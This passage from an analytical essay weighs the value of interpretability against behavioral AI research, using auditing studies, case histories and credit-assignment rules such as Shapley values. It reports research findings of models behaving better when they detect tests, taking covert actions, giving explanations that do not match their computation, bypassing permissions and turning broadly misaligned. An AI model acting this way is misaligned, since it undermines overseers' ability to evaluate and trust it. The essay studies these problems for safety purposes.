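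Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why interpretability might do better in practice. Interpretability is most useful for questions that nobody can answer by running an edited prompt, such as whether a model internally represents its situation as a possible test without mentioning this in its output. Most of the behaviors they studied were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. A more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code designed to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation inside the model.

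Real investigations also often concern what a model believed, and researchers can focus on cases where a tool produces something unusually specific or surprising. Agents in the study could read activations but not alter them, so the study didn't measure how useful steering is. Altering activations would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict.

These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about beliefs often imply claims about causes. If a model bypassed its permissions because it thought doing so was legitimate, that is reassuring only if it wouldn't have bypassed them otherwise. They also consider the lack of uplift on simple, checkable behaviors a bad sign for harder ones. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* and other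 later studies have tested the same tools on different questions. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still lists making such tools useful to agents as an open problem. The review bases this on the CHIVE result, so it isn't independent evidence.

Companies could learn more from investigations they already carry out. When they release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's include case studies in which researchers used interpretability tools to explain something the model did. Karvonen and colleagues note that most system-card case studies lack a comparison with what someone could explain from the transcript alone, so we generally can't tell how much evidence the tools added. A company could provide this comparison with little extra work by having a second investigator write down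 an explanation from the transcript before seeing any tool output.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether two older Claude models could guess four explanations that researchers had reached using natural-language autoencoders. They gave each model a description of each behavior and asked for five possible causes. For every behavior and both models, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This suggests that the explanations could have been proposed without the autoencoders, though an investigator would still need to find out which guess was right.

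The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the answers and may have included helpful details. One explanation was that Claude plans its rhymes in advance, which interpretability researchers had already reported for an earlier Claude model. If the guesses drew on that work, they are weak evidence about a world without interpretability.

### A model trained to report on itself

A November 2026 experiment found a large advantage for a method that can draw on a model's internals without translating them into terms a person can understand. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of Qwen with an added role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model did. The observer shares the model's parameters and activations, so it can use information that doesn't appear in the transcript.

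The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907 on tests of sycophancy, lying, cheating on programming tasks and similar behaviors. A more capable outside model that read the transcript scored 0.828, and activation oracles scored 0.796. Two other outside models, trained on the same data as the observer, scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that sharing the model's internals helps the observer.

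But these two models did worse than the outside model that had no such training, so they may have been poor monitors. The observer also lost its advantage when the methods could reason before answering, and did about as well as the outside transcript reader. In a related test with smaller models, Karvonen and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behavior did no better than a different model trained on the same data.

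If the observer's advantage holds up, it will be hard to decide which field should get the credit. The method needs access to the model's parameters, but using it doesn't require understanding any activations. Access to a model's internals could therefore be valuable even if interpretability researchers' tools for explaining them are not.

### Planted behaviors, known answers and general conclusions

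Planting behaviors can make interpretability tools look better than they are. Training a model on one narrow behavior often leaves unusual traces in its activations. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for the word among concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the prompt. An ordinary behavior is usually caused by something in the prompt, so no such concept stands out. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why the same tools helped in auditing games but not in their experiment. Planting can also favor behavioral tools. In AuditBench, having the model continue plain text worked best on models that had learned their behavior from documents, which are also plain text.

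Researchers who plant a behavior also know the right answer, whereas someone investigating a real model has to decide what to believe. AuditBench counted a run as successful if any of ten guesses was right, so an agent could succeed without knowing which one. A tool that helped it choose between those guesses would have received no credit for doing so. Such help could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a model, especially if the behavioral evidence supports several explanations equally well.

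These results apply to the tools of 2025 and 2026, and better tools could change them. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about a day trying to improve on their methods. After 78 experiments, it had raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points over relevance patching, which suggests that large gains will require new ideas. Behavioral tools will improve too, and they might already be better if the people and money that went into interpretability had gone into behavioral research. As in the rediscovery tests, agents without interpretability tools may have benefited from interpretability papers in their training data.

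Finally, these experiments test whether investigators can detect a behavior or predict what one model will do, not whether they can reach general scientific conclusions, such as that many language models copy text using induction heads. A fairer test of interpretability's value for reaching such conclusions would give two groups of agents the same models and several weeks to study them, but give only one group interpretability tools. Each group would write down general claims about how such models behave, and the organizers would check those claims on models that neither group had seen. Even this test would miss conclusions that are valuable mainly because they change how people build later models, since that value might take years to appear.

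## Interpretability findings traced case by case

We can use the history of actual findings to study the general conclusions that auditing experiments leave out. For each finding, we can check whether another interpretability group reached the same result and whether behavioral researchers reached the same conclusion without looking inside the model.

### Duplicates within interpretability

Nobody appears to have counted how often interpretability groups duplicate each other's work, but some of the field's best-known results were each reached by more than one group. Two groups introduced sparse autoencoders for language models less than five weeks apart. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in September, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed on October 4.

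Both groups were responding to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic. It argued that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, and it proposed learning a "dictionary" of these combinations. Bricken and colleagues describe the work that led to the September paper as independent of their own, but Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, of the Anthropic team, for comments on an earlier draft. They also credit a 2021 paper by Zeyu Yun and colleagues that had already applied a similar method to a language model.

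The two studies differ in ways that affect how replaceable each was. Cunningham and colleagues studied two small multi-layer models and could train an autoencoder in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so many other people could have done the same. Their method worked best on the main stream of information passing between a model's layers. Many of the features it learned from the layers of neurons never became active. Bricken and colleagues studied neurons of this kind in a one-layer model. They trained on 8 billion samples of activity and periodically reset features that had stopped being active.

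If the two papers were complete substitutes, removing the September paper would delay the method by less than five weeks. At a discount rate of 5%, the paper's counterfactual share would be below 0.5%. The true share is higher because each group solved problems that the other had not.

The second pair concerns in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow". In October 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*) and Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*) both reported that models compress such a task into a single vector, or list of numbers. When researchers insert this vector into the model as it processes a new prompt, the model often performs the task without any examples.

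Todd and colleagues say that Hendel and colleagues had independently observed a "cousin" of their vectors. Hendel and colleagues took the model's internal state at the final arrow and inserted it into a prompt without examples. This preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models achieved with examples, compared with 10–20% for models that received neither examples nor a vector. Todd and colleagues instead added together the average outputs of a small set of attention heads. On six tasks, their vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, while a simpler vector, made by averaging internal states, raised it only to 9.5%. We can't compare these results directly with those of Hendel and colleagues, who replaced the internal state instead of adding to it and used different tasks.

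More than two groups may have made the discovery. Hendel and colleagues mention similar concurrent work by Jack Merullo and others, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) names a third method, in-context vectors, as concurrent with the first two.

Later work often cites such papers side by side. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) lists the papers on the three kinds of vector together in its references, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists the two autoencoder papers next to each other, so Bikard's citation method would have a good chance of finding both groups.

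These duplicates are strong evidence that any single group was replaceable, but almost no evidence about whether interpretability as a field was, because every group had to examine or alter a model's internals. Behavioral researchers had known since 2020 that language models could learn from examples in a prompt, but no one had shown from behavior that a single vector could replace those examples.

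### Three routes to a conclusion

To learn how replaceable interpretability research is, we need to compare when it and behavioral research reached each conclusion. Sometimes researchers notice a behavior first and find the mechanism later. In other cases, both approaches support the same conclusion, or only studies of internals have reached it so far.

Sorting individual conclusions is better than sorting whole topics, because behavioral researchers might establish that a model does something, while only interpretability researchers establish how, and both might find evidence about when. Crediting the whole topic to whoever published first would hide these differences. The four cases below are well documented, and each includes work on both behavior and internals.

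### Planning in a game-playing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the game by trial and error, without giving them the rules or a search procedure. They then asked whether the agents had learned to plan.

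They took a "behaviourist approach" to this question. They doubted that a network's inner workings should disqualify it as a planner if it imitated one almost perfectly. They therefore tested whether the agents could solve unfamiliar levels, learn from a limited number of levels, and benefit from extra time to think. Their main agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Making agents wait for several steps before their first move improved their results on harder levels by about 5%.

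Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, argued that these results only partly answered the question, since a collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behavior. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity and found that this activity represented where the agent would move and which way it would push each box. These representations became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

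To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's activity to represent the long route. When they did this in its last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In levels where the long route was for pushing a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. They also found signs that the agent builds its plans starting from both the boxes and the targets.

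Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of internal plan in concurrent work, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But the two teams shared an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted parts of their classifiers from the other team's. These two papers are therefore weaker evidence of replaceability than the two on task vectors.

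The teams also disagree about how much planning the agent does. Bush and colleagues see signs that it evaluates plans and revises bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal estimate of how good each plan was and couldn't find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the best. Studying the internals settled whether the agent has a plan, but did not immediately settle whether it searches for one.

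Behavioral researchers had concluded by 2019 that the agent acted with foresight and made use of extra thinking time. They had not established that it stored a plan, or that it planned from both ends of the route. They could have strengthened the case for foresight by moving a distant wall and checking whether the agent's first moves changed. Planning from both ends might also show in behavior, since an agent that only planned forward might need more thinking time when the difficult part of a route was near the target. But many different procedures could produce that pattern. Even the AI agents in Du and Chung's rediscovery test, which could examine the internals, did not discover the planning from both ends.

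Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible move, and that its internal plan changes 60% faster while it does so. They think forced waiting helped the agent in 2019 because it provided time that the agent would otherwise have had to create by circling. Anyone watching the agent play could have seen the circling, but they would have needed other evidence that it was using the time to plan. They could have reduced the penalty for standing still and checked whether the agent waited instead of circling. The team also ran this test, and the agent did wait instead.

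Behavioral research on planning has also continued. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that agents trained by trial and error in a foraging game return to earlier locations and explore where they are uncertain, as agents with an explicit model of their world typically do. The study also decoded information from the agents' internal activity, so it is hard to classify as either behavioral or interpretability research.

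### Awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes it and behaves better as a result. The earliest well-known example of a model recognizing a test came from its ordinary output. In March 2024, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find a sentence about pizza toppings hidden in a long collection of unrelated documents. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it to test whether the model was paying attention.

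Later, in May 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability behaviorally by asking models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. However, a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted.

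In July 2025, Jord Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers that could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, Anthropic suppressed representations related to recognizing artificial situations. The model then misbehaved more in some tests, which suggests that some of its good behavior depended on recognizing such situations.

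Behavioral researchers reached a similar causal conclusion at almost the same time. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied models that often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. By changing this reasoning, they found evidence that awareness of being tested made the models less likely to take covert actions. Both approaches supported the conclusion that good test results may overstate how well a model will behave in use.

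Editing written reasoning works only if the model writes that it may be in a test. If it recognizes the test without writing so, a behavioral researcher can make the test more realistic and see whether the model's behavior changes. But the researcher has to guess which details give the test away, and the more realistic version may differ in other ways that affect behavior. Studying internals has a similar weakness, because a classifier trained on test prompts may detect their style rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. Suppressing the representation of that belief and observing the model's behavior gives better evidence, but this combines interpretability with a behavioral test.

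### Explanations that do not match the computation

Companies would like to monitor models by reading their stated reasoning, so it matters whether that reasoning reflects how the models reach their answers. In May 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this without examining the models' internals. They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

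In July 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut short or altered models' written reasoning to see whether the final answers changed. Often they didn't, which suggested that the models sometimes didn't depend on that reasoning. By mid-2023, behavioral researchers had established that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer, and that a model may reach the same answer without the written reasoning.

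Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Turpin showed that an influence on models' answers was missing from the reasoning they wrote before answering. The arithmetic example instead concerns an explanation that a model gave afterward. To see that this explanation was wrong, the researchers had to know how the model had actually done the arithmetic, which behavioral work hadn't identified.

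Behavioral evidence could probably have cast doubt on the schoolbook explanation, but I doubt that it could have identified the two parallel calculations with much confidence. If a model often got the last digit right but missed the total by ten, we might suspect that it handled the two separately. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 also makes this error, though, answering 85 instead of 95. Answers of 105 would be stronger evidence of separate calculations, but a model that almost always adds two-digit numbers correctly would make few errors of any kind.

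Another example in the same Anthropic paper would have been easier to find from the model's outputs alone. A user gives Haiku a difficult calculation involving a cosine and suggests an answer. The researchers found that the model worked backward from the suggested answer to choose a value for the cosine. A behavioral researcher could suggest several different answers and check whether the reported cosine changed to match. This would establish that the model was fitting its working to the suggested answer, but it wouldn't show which features were involved.

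### Broad misalignment after narrow training

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This surprising effect became known as emergent misalignment.

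The controls also gave evidence about the cause. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared. The model therefore seemed to have learned something from the assistant's apparent intentions, since the code alone did not produce the effect.

Owain Evans, who led the project, said that before publication the team asked other researchers how surprising they would find various possible results, including the real one. He said the researchers found the real result highly surprising. Interpretability had evidently not led them to predict it.

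Researchers identified the mechanism within four months. In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training. They found a feature, which they called a "toxic persona", associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The same month, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that a single direction in one misaligned model's activity could also be used to reduce misalignment in models trained on different harmful data. Here again, two interpretability results overlapped.

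By definition, behavioral research could not have identified a shared internal feature, but it could have reached the more general idea that bad training examples teach a model to act as a bad character. The control with the computer security class already suggested this. After similar training, some of OpenAI's reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, and reading that reasoning is a behavioral method.

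OpenAI also found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples could largely restore its normal behavior. A developer could try this remedy without knowing about the persona feature. The feature would be more valuable if it revealed a problem that developers' behavioral tests had missed. Wang and colleagues proposed using it to predict misalignment, but estimating what that adds would require a comparison with equally thorough behavioral tests.

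### The cases side by side

A case is censored if behavioral research could reach the conclusion but apparently hasn't. The table uses the dates of the main publications, and I measured censored times to early December 2026.

| Case | What behavioral research found | What research on internals found | Have behavioral researchers reached the internal finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in Sokoban | The agent acts with foresight and benefits from thinking time (2019) | The agent stores a plan and seems to build it from both ends (2025) | Apparently not; censored after 20 months |
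| Awareness of being tested | Models can identify tests and sometimes mention them (2024–2025) | Internal signals of artificial situations affect conduct (2025) | Largely, by editing written reasoning |
| Explanations and computation | Stated reasoning omits things that changed the answer (2023) | Haiku adds by combining an estimate with an exact last digit (2025) | Apparently not; censored after 20 months |
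| Broad misalignment | Narrow training can cause broad misbehavior (February 2025) | A shared persona feature helps control the misbehavior (June 2025) | Partly, from controls and written reasoning |

The two censored cases are very weak evidence that behavioral research would take a long time to reach the same conclusions. Together they cover about 3.3 years without a rediscovery. If both had the same constant rate, even a rate of 0.9 rediscoveries a year would leave a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Behavioral researchers also have little reason to look for these conclusions now that interpretability researchers have published them.

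Some findings, such as which of an agent's channels store its plan, don't belong in this calculation because a behavioral researcher could never discover them.

We also can't use the table to estimate how often behavioral work comes first. These cases are famous, and we included them because both behavioral and interpretability work had produced findings about them. Even if they were a random sample, behavioral work coming first in all four would be consistent with a true rate as low as 40%. A proper estimate would require a census, for example of every interpretability finding at one conference, and the researchers would have to decide what counted as the same conclusion before looking up any dates.

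### Is knowing the mechanism a separate discovery?

A skeptic can argue that in all four cases, behavioral researchers found the phenomenon that mattered and interpretability researchers explained it afterward. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* described this pattern in 2023. Segerie, who wrote it, asked for counterexamples and predicted that if a company ever announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, it would probably have used ordinary prompting and not interpretability alone.

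On this reading, the later work added detail but did not change what anyone should do. Developers already had reason to distrust models' stated reasoning in 2023, and they could have tested for emergent misalignment as soon as Betley and colleagues described it. The strongest skeptical claim is that interpretability had almost no counterfactual value in these cases, because the useful conclusion was available before research on the models' internals began.

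However, the order of discovery partly reflects how interpretability researchers choose their projects. Segerie points out that they almost always begin with a set of prompts that produce the behavior they want to explain. If they study only known behaviors, the behavior will always be discovered first, whether or not studying internals could have revealed something new. The agent's habit of walking in circles is a partial counterexample, since interpretability researchers reported it and used the agent's internal plan to explain it.

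Proponents reply that discovering a mechanism is different from discovering a behavior. Everyone already knew that the Sokoban agent performed well with extra time. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether this was because it was planning, since the same performance could have had another cause. Potts compares AI researchers who dismiss theories about mechanisms to epidemiologists who think they don't need genetics. He would rely mainly on behavioral testing for now, but expects it to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

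Understanding a mechanism can also let people do something new. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located the parts of the Sokoban agent that extend its plans one square at a time. When they strengthened these parts by a factor of 1.4, the agent could solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. They could not have worked out which parts to strengthen from the 2019 behavioral results. But this was one level of a game, and someone who only wanted an agent for large levels could have trained it on them.

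I think the proponents are right that these are separate discoveries, but the value of the later one depends on how much of its benefit behavioral research had already supplied. If that fraction is f, work on internals can add only the remaining 1 − f, however long behavioral researchers would have taken to find the mechanism. For a company deciding whether to trust a model's explanations, f might have been 90% by 2023, leaving 10% for the arithmetic result. For a scientist who wants to know how the model adds, f might be close to zero. So to estimate a mechanism's value, we have to say who would use it and which of their decisions it would change.

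## Dividing credit between two approaches that could each succeed

Credit is hardest to divide when interpretability and behavioral research would each have produced the whole benefit. Suppose a company must decide in December whether to trust its safety tests. In June, an interpretability team and a behavioral team independently discover that the company's model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Without either team, the company would still have learned this in time from the other. Each team's counterfactual value is therefore zero, although the company would not have known if both teams had been absent.

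A result is overdetermined when two causes were each enough to produce it. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented independently at roughly the same time.

Now suppose the behavioral team would have finished in September. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can. Removing the interpretability team delays the finding by three months, while removing the behavioral team changes nothing. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) discusses David Lewis's idea that a cause may change when or how an event happens without changing whether it happens. On this account, the interpretability team caused the June discovery, and its contribution is worth whatever the company gained by having the finding three months earlier. If the company doesn't use the finding until December,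 it gains nothing from the earlier discovery, and both teams' counterfactual value is again zero.

### Parfit on what people do together

One remedy is to give each contributor an equal share of the total, but this can lead people to make worse choices, as Derek Parfit shows in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four others are already willing to go. If you join them, your share of the rescue is twenty lives, but you could save ten different people by going elsewhere. Anyone who maximizes their share will join the platform, and those ten people will die needlessly. Parfit concludes that we should choose the act that results in people benefiting most, which is a counterfactual rule.

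The counterfactual rule has trouble with overdetermined harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither made any difference, but it seems absurd that neither acted wrongly. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, and right because it belongs to a set that together benefits someone. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the outcome by all acting differently. This rules out bystanders, because the two gunmen could have prevented the death without anyone else acting differently.

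Parfit's rule credits the interpretability and behavioral teams jointly with the June discovery, but it doesn't divide the credit between them. There may also be no single smallest group. Suppose the company acts only if at least two teams report the same finding, and three teams report it. Removing any two would stop the company from acting, so there are three equally small groups.

In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) later called the appeal to joint effects his own mistake and argued that we can always judge single acts by their effects. People usually have to act without knowing what others will do, so they should consider the expected effect of their own act. If the behavioral team might have failed, the interpretability team's work was worth doing in June, even though we now know that both succeeded. Parfit also denied that there is a fixed quantity of blame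 to share out, since two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that one would deserve alone. If credit works the same way, the credits for a discovery need not add up to its value.

### The Shapley value

Sempere thinks they should add up, and proposes the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and record how much value each adds on joining. Each contributor's credit is the average of this amount over every possible order. Let v(I) be the value that interpretability would produce alone, v(B) the value that behavioral research would produce alone, and v(I, B) the value with both. If there is no value with neither, interpretability's credit is

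½·v(I) + ½·[v(I, B) − v(B)]

The Shapley value gives Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for calculus. It is the only rule with all four of these properties: the credits add up to the total value, contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal credit, someone who never adds anything gets none, and credits from separate projects can be added together.

An invented example shows how the rule differs from counterfactual credit. Suppose that interpretability alone would have a 0.4 chance of making a finding in time, behavioral research alone would have a 0.5 chance, and the two together have a 0.6 chance:

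| | Added by interpretability | Added by behavioral research |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability joins first | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Behavioral research joins first | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley credit (average of the two orders) | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual credit (added when joining last) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The Shapley credits add up to 0.6, but the counterfactual credits total 0.3. If neither approach helps or hinders the other, the missing 0.3 is the chance that both would succeed (0.4 + 0.5 − 0.6). Counterfactual credit excludes this overlap, while the Shapley value splits it equally. If the two approaches succeeded independently, the overlap would be 0.2 and their combined chance would be 0.7, so in this example they tend to succeed on the same problems.

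Each contributor can also get some credit without the amounts adding up to a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a measure under which someone who votes for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. The measure is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this person's vote became decisive. Each voter is therefore one sixth responsible for the 11–0 victory, while each of the six winning voters is fully responsible for the 6–5 one. The two teams in June would get one half each, as they would under the Shapley value. This measure fits Parfit's later view better than the Shapley value does, because it doesn't treat responsibility as something to share out.

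### Objections to the Shapley value

*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that the rule can recommend a worse choice when other people have already acted. Suppose a $2,000 project would produce 15 units of value and another donor has already paid half. You can pay the other $1,000 or spend it on a separate project that produces 10 units. Your Shapley credit for the shared project is only 7.5, so the rule favors the separate one, although completing the shared project would do more good. Ord suggests treating settled decisions as part of the background and dividing credit only among people who are still deciding.

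Sempere replies that this would let people manipulate each other. A donor who knows that others treat early commitments as fixed can commit to a favorite charity first and leave them to fund the rest. A laboratory could do the same by starting its preferred half of a joint project. His reply is somewhat persuasive when the same organizations deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't help someone decide what to do now about money that has already been spent.

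Sempere also argues that the Shapley value gives the right answer about the trapped miners if we include the ten people you could save elsewhere. With the numbers he suggests, your Shapley value is 28 lives if you go elsewhere and 26 if you join the platform.

Sempere concedes that the answer depends on how we group the contributors. Suppose behavioral research and three interpretability laboratories could each have made a finding alone. Interpretability gets half the credit if we count it as one contributor, but three quarters if we count the laboratories separately, because each of the four contributors then gets a quarter. In Sempere's own example, a charity's reminders persuade people to use a government's vaccination program. The charity's credit falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he counts the government as ten necessary agencies instead of one. An estimator should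 therefore fix the grouping before looking at the results.

The rule also needs information that we rarely have. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that the Shapley value could in principle handle benefits that appear only when enough people contribute. But calculating it requires knowing what various hypothetical groups would have achieved. Comparing two fields requires three such values, of which we can observe at most one, and comparing ten laboratories requires 1,023.

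In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) consider a researcher who can reach the same result by different routes. One route uses only the researcher's own work and is worth 0.1 to society, while the other relies entirely on a colleague's work and is worth 1. The Shapley value gives the researcher 0.1 for the first route and nothing for the second, so the researcher has an incentive to choose the route that is worth less to society. They prove that this problem affects every rule that distributes exactly the total value, gives nothing to people who could never contribute, and meets a weaker version of the condition that credits from separate projects add up.

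They also prove that under Shapley's conditions, credit can't depend on routes that the researcher didn't take. If we consider only the work that went into an interpretability paper, behavioral research gets no credit, even if it could have reached the same conclusion. To give it credit, we have to include that possibility in v(B), the value that behavioral research would have produced alone. The proof allows this, but the result then depends on our estimate of v(B), which skeptics and proponents of interpretability disagree about.

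### Past credit and the next dollar

The Shapley value is most useful for dividing credit for something that has already happened, such as when a committee splits a prize between two fields. It is less useful for deciding what to fund. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gives the example of three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, and this is its counterfactual credit. The three credits add up to 37.5%, but the chance of getting a vaccine is 87.5%. The essay argues that funders who rely on the 12.5% figure could reject all three teams even when a vaccine is well worth having.

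A commenter replies that 12.5% is correct for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If all three might withdraw, no team can assume this, and each needs a new estimate. The discussion also shows that too many teams can go ahead if they decide by Shapley value. If a vaccine is worth 8 units and each team costs 2, the expected net gain is 2 with one or two teams and 1 with three. With three teams, each has a Shapley value of one third after costs, so all of them go ahead, even though the third adds 1 unit of expected value at a cost of 2.

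Both rules can fail in the example with chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the finding is worth $10 million and each approach costs $2.2 million. The counterfactual credits are worth $1 million and $2 million, so if each funder relies on them, both withdraw and nobody makes the finding. The Shapley credits are worth $2.5 million and $3.5 million, so both stay, for a net gain of $1.6 million. Funding behavioral research alone would produce a net gain of $2.8 million. Someone who can decide for both fields should therefore compare the complete plans instead of relying on either kind of credit. Counterfactual credit is suited to the narrower decision of whether to keep one approach, given that the other will continue.

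Neither rule shows where a funder should put the next dollar. Suppose both fields are already funded, and another $1 million would raise the combined chance of success from 60% to 63% if it went to interpretability, but only to 61% if it went to behavioral research. The money should go to interpretability, even though behavioral research gets more credit under both rules. Parfit makes the general point that when the effect of one more contribution differs from the average effect, we should use the effect of one more.

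### When a second route confirms the first

So far, we have assumed that a second discovery of the same result adds nothing, but it can make people more confident that the result is true. Suppose that before either June study, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model recognizes tests. The interpretability study would give a positive result 80% of the time if the model recognizes them, and 20% if it doesn't. A positive result therefore raises the probability to 80%. If the behavioral study has the same error rates and its errors are independent, a second positive result raises the probability to 94%, while a negative one lowers it to 50%.

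The value of the behavioral study depends on whether it could change a decision. Suppose redesigning the tests costs $3 million and failing to fix a real problem costs $5 million. The company should redesign the tests if the probability of a problem is above 60%, so it would redesign them based on the interpretability study alone. The behavioral study would change that decision only if its result is negative, which happens 32% of the time. In that case, leaving the tests alone has an expected cost of $2.5 million, which is $0.5 million less than redesigning them. The behavioral study is therefore worth $160,000 on average (0.32 × $0.5 million), even if the company runs it only to check what it already believes.

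Shared assumptions make this check weaker. If the behavioral study repeats the interpretability study's result half of the time, regardless of whether that result is correct, a second positive result raises the probability only from 80% to 86%. The chance of a negative result falls to 16%, and the value of the behavioral study falls to $80,000. If the behavioral study always repeats the earlier result, it is worth nothing.

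This could easily happen. Both teams might use the same test prompts, so the interpretability team's classifier and the model's behavior could both be responding to the style of those prompts. They might also use the same AI model to write the prompts and interpret the results.

A tool can also repeat evidence the investigator already has. If a model writes that it might be in a test, a description of its activations at that point will probably mention tests too. Karvonen and colleagues say such corroboration can still be valuable, but a more realistic version of the test would give the company a more independent check.

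### A complete estimate for one finding

In a hypothetical example, interpretability researchers discover that a common training method teaches models to hide that they recognize tests. Developers who know this can change the method. All the numbers in this estimate are assumptions, including the benefit b of $1 million a year. In the comparison world, there is no interpretability research, and we assume that the people and money it would have used go into work unrelated to AI.

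As before, q is the chance that behavioral researchers would never have made the finding, h is their rediscovery rate otherwise, and r is the discount rate. The deadline, D, is the number of years until developers abandon the training method and the finding stops being useful. Benefits arrive throughout that period, unlike in the earlier examples where people needed a finding on a single date. The counterfactual value is

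V = q·b·(1 − e^(−rD))/r + (1 − q)·b·(1 − e^(−(r+h)D))/(r + h)

The first term covers the possibility that nobody else would have made the finding, and the second covers the benefits before someone else makes it. These are the results for three sets of assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of never, q | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Assumed rediscovery rate, h | 50% | 15% | 5% |
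| Assumed discount rate, r | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Assumed deadline, D | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Gross value | $1.8 million | $4.4 million | $9.1 million |
| Counterfactual value | $1.2 million | $3.4 million | $8.1 million |
| Counterfactual share | 66% | 77% | 90% |

The middle rediscovery rate is somewhat above the 10% a year that Clancy suggests for important papers. The low case allows for AI systems doing much of the research. The three cases give low, middle and high dollar values, but they don't cover the full range of shares. A short deadline reduces the dollar value but raises the share, because behavioral researchers have less time to catch up. The share is 25% under the least favorable combination of assumptions and 98% under the most favorable.

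To see which input matters most, we can start from the middle case and change one input at a time to its low-case or high-case value:

| Input changed | Counterfactual value | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|
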